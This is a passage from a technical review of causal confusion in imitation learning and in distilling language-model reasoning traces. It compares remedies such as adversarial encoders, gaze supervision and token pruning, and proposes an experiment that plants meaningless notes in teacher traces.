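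The first term rewards correct predictions. The middle term is an information bottleneck, which penalises the encoder for passing on unnecessary information. The last term rewards the encoder when the adversary fails.

In the traffic-light recording, the driver presses the throttle in 40 frames and was already pressing it in 39 of them. An adversary given the current action can therefore predict "throttle" for the previous one and be right 39 times. Hiding the previous action helps the encoder only in the remaining frame, where the light has just changed and a copying policy would wrongly continue to brake.

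In Hopper, a network could recover the previous action from an ordinary clone's internal features with a mean squared error of 0.0004. With the adversary, the error rose to 0.0060, close to the 0.0050 obtained from the current action alone, so the adversary had removed nearly all the extra information about the previous action. An adversary that did not receive the current action raised the reward only from 293 to 322, while the full method raised it to 1,086.

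| Task | Ordinary cloning | Mask search | Full adversarial method | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 145 | 1086 | 978 | 1120 |
| Reacher | −64 | −68 | −54 | −52 | −15 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 474 | 1296 | 701 | 2170 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 714 | 1250 | 1080 | 1270 |

De Haan and colleagues' mask search did worse than ordinary cloning in all four tasks, even though it could interact with the environment. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the search's failure to separate the features, which is plausible given the result of rotating MountainCar's inputs. They could not run the search on the two tasks with the largest observations. Their own method did not improve results much when the policy received images.

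### Random starting states and human gaze

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify nuisance features without using rewards or querying the expert. They assume that researchers can choose each demonstration's starting state, that the expert responds only to features that reflect the system's underlying state, and that the expert follows the same rules throughout the task.

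Suppose each drive starts at a random distance from a pedestrian. That distance affects both the pedestrian's size in the first image and whether the driver soon brakes. It doesn't affect the brake light in the first image, because nobody has driven yet. The method keeps a feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related to both the feature and the expert's actions over the next few steps. Otherwise, it hides the feature.

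With enough demonstrations, and if its assumptions hold, the method is very unlikely to hide a true cause. It can still keep a nuisance feature, such as the pedestrian's shadow, which depends on the same distance. Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm, with the previous action drawn in the corner of each image. It clearly outperformed ordinary cloning in both tasks. It did almost as well as covering the corner by hand in the pole task, but fell short of that in the arm task, probably because the features were not fully separated.

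A human expert's gaze can also show which features matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing 15 Atari games and driving in a simulator. Their method adds a second loss to cloning, which penalises the policy when the parts of the image that most activate its network differ from the parts the person looked at. The method assumes that the person's gaze would stay the same if the nuisance features changed. The policy needs gaze data only during training.

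When the previous action appeared on the screen, GABRIL improved on cloning by an average of 27.1% across the 15 games, compared with 13.0% on the unaltered games. In some games, it recovered only part of the lost score. In Qbert, adding the previous action cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raised it to 5,840. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that they did not design the method for the copycat problem. Gaze can direct a policy away from a digit in the corner, but not away from a past action that the policy infers from the movement of objects it has to watch.

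### What carries over to reasoning traces

Text resembles the Atari screen more than MountainCar's list of inputs, because the number of times "Wait" has appeared, the length of a trace and the quality of its checking are not single inputs that a mask could hide. These features also tend to rise together. Deleting every "Wait" shortens the trace as well, and may leave some sentences without a clear purpose.

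Researchers can easily edit traces and have the teacher continue the edited version as often as they like. SCOTT's rationales for wrong answers were an intervention of this kind. Researchers can also change how the teacher writes. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the generating model, the problems and the correctness filter the same, and varied only whether the model saw the answer before writing. Showing it the answer made the traces worse for training in a way that the filter could not detect.

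Editing a teacher's traces can also show what a student depends on. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), altering the sentences where a teacher backtracked harmed a three-billion-parameter student much more than altering random sentences did. Backtracking sentences are therefore poor candidates for removal, though the result doesn't show whether the student needed their content or only their form.

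Some methods try to find a misleading feature that nobody has named. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for it in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The method then adjusts the training updates to remove the misleading correlation but leaves the feature available to the model. This resembles Wen and colleagues' adversary, which removes only the surplus information about the previous action.

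*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) instead looks for misleading training examples. It gives an example less weight if learning from it mostly changes how the model predicts the final answer and doesn't help on a separate set of validation problems. The method depends on the choice of validation problems, because a shortcut that also works on them would appear useful.

### Pruning words that distract the student

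In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a teacher to decide which tokens a student should ignore. They start with problems that the teacher solves and the student doesn't. For each token, they measure how sensitive each model's loss is to a small change in that token, then rescale each model's sensitivities to a 0–1 range. They subtract the student's sensitivity from the teacher's and rescale the differences to the same range.

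Tokens with the lowest values affect the student much more than the teacher. Suppose the differences in one problem range from −0.8 to 0.4 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A token with a sensitivity of 0.85 for the student and 0.05 for the teacher has a difference of −0.8, which becomes 0. A difference of −0.5 becomes 0.25. With a threshold of 0.10, the method flags only the first token. It also requires both models to answer correctly after the flagged text is removed.

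The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the original text X and on a copy without the flagged text A:

$$L = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid X)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid X \setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X \setminus A)\big)$$

Guo and colleagues prune only the question in one version and also prune the earlier part of the response in another. The second version is closer to removing a nuisance from a reasoning trace. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests and three programming tests. The teachers had 70 and 72 billion parameters.

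| Student | Subject | Ordinary distillation | Pruned questions | Pruned questions and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Mathematics | 33.0 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Programming | 17.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Mathematics | 50.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Programming | 31.9 | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B) | Mathematics | 60.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B) | Programming | 19.8 | 21.0 | 21.9 |

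Pruning both the questions and the responses improved on ordinary distillation by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Most of the gain came from pruning the questions, and pruning the responses added 0 to 1.3 points. When the researchers deleted the same number of tokens at random, accuracy fell on two of the three mathematics tests, so the choice of tokens mattered.

How much the researchers removed at once also mattered. On MATH-500, the three-billion-parameter student scored 50.0% after ordinary distillation, 49.2% when they removed all the flagged tokens together, and 54.4% when they removed one continuous stretch at a time. They suspect that removing all the tokens together made the text incoherent.

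The selection rule comes close to the strict test for causal confusion proposed earlier, because the flagged text makes the student fail and the teacher doesn't need it. However, the rule checks only whether the teacher's final answer is still correct, not whether its next step stays the same. Many small changes to the wording might also correct a student's mistake, so the accuracy gain from deleting flagged tokens is weak evidence. Deletion raised accuracy on mathematics problems by over 20% without any training, but the researchers measured this on problems the student had already failed, where a change could only help. Testing the trained students on problems with new distracting text would show more directly whether they had learned to ignore it.

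### Scoring by returns and rewarding final answers

Reinforcement learning on final answers resembles de Haan and colleagues' search by returns. Both methods try a policy, observe only the overall result and favour whatever did well. De Haan and colleagues show that their search is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the only action is to choose a mask. The search learns one weight per feature, which helps explain why tens of episodes can be enough. Reinforcement learning on a language model adjusts the model's parameters directly, so it has far more to learn, but it doesn't need a list of features.

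Both methods remove a nuisance only if it lowers the reward. In the driving example, hiding the radio would not have raised the reward. Similarly, when Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded maze models for correct paths, the models became more accurate, but their traces did not become more valid.

Running the policy also has to break the misleading correlation. Running a driving policy does this automatically for the brake light, and running a student does it for features of the student's own writing, such as "Wait". But the student doesn't write the question, so a hint in the question stays as reliable during reinforcement learning as before. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with hidden hints, and counts an answer as a shortcut if it is correct with the hint and wrong without it. The difference between features the student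 writes and hints in the question could explain why Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced spurious correlations, while a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints drifted towards using the hints.

### Planting a marker in the traces

A researcher could test for causal confusion directly by adding a meaningless marker to a teacher's traces, training a student on them and then breaking the link between the marker and the teacher's next step. No published study appears to have done this, though several have done parts of it.

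*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that a model can learn to respond to an arbitrary phrase. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a training collection and trained Olmo-3-7B on 10 billion tokens of it. When told to "Think duck duck goose", the model scored 17% on MATH-500, compared with 6% without the replacement. The phrase prompted useful reasoning here, so relying on it did no harm.

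Watermarking studies mark the traces by slightly biasing the teacher's choice of words. *TextSeal* (2026) tests whether students inherit that bias. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), students trained on watermarked traces were as accurate as one trained on clean traces. But a watermark doesn't indicate which step should come next, so a student couldn't use it as a shortcut.

Other studies break a correlation but don't use reasoning traces. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) adds "xxxx" to 90% of negative texts and "yyyy" to 90% of positive ones in a classification task. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trains a model on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance go with higher ratings, then tests it on reviews with the pattern reversed. Telling the model during training to rely on the pattern made it do so less afterwards.

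*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) comes closer with synthetic arithmetic. A model calculates (a − b) × c in two steps, keeping only the remainder after division by 38. It skips the intermediate step more often when c is 0, 2 or 19, which narrow down the possible answers. However, c does affect the answer, and skipping the subtraction is sound when c is 0.

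The missing experiment could use the multiplication example. Researchers would write 1,000 partial traces that end in a product, make half of the products wrong, and have the teacher continue each trace. Suppose the teacher always corrects the wrong products and keeps the right ones. A program would then insert a note just after each product, so that "Note A" follows 90% of the wrong products and "Note B" follows 90% of the right ones. Because the notes would be added after the teacher had written its continuations, they could not have influenced the teacher. A control student would train on the same traces with the notes assigned at random.

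For testing, the program would again insert the notes but change how often they match the product. The table shows how often three kinds of student would make the right decision about whether to correct a product.

| Student | Notes match 90% of the time | Notes match 50% of the time | Notes match 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every product perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checks with 80% reliability and ignores the notes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
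| Follows the notes | 90% | 50% | 10% |

On familiar data, the student that follows the notes does better than the one that checks imperfectly. Even an ideal learner would follow the notes if its own checks were only 80% reliable, because when a note and a check disagreed, the note would be right 69% of the time, assuming the learner's errors were unrelated to the notes. Weak students should therefore be more vulnerable than strong ones.

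Causal confusion would be established if the student followed the notes when they no longer matched, while the teacher and the control student still relied on the product. If both students relied on the product, the notes would be harmless. If both did badly regardless of the notes, they would probably lack the skill to check. A student that followed the notes only for large numbers would be using them where its own checking was unreliable.

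Researchers could then vary the training data. If the cause is covariate shift, as Spencer and colleagues argue, adding more traces in which the note and the product disagree should reduce the problem, at least for a student that can check. If the note always matched the product, no number of traces would show which of the two the teacher had responded to.

Letting the student write its own notes would also be useful. If it wrote "Note A" because it had checked the product and found an error, the marker would have become a useful record of its work. Forcing the wrong note on that student would lower its accuracy, even though relying on notes did no harm in normal use.

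The same set-up would allow a fair comparison of remedies. On-policy distillation with the notes inserted at random should teach the student to ignore them, provided the teacher ignores them too. Reinforcement learning on problems where the notes still matched 90% of the time could make the student rely on them more, because a student whose own checks are right 80% of the time would earn more reward by following the notes.
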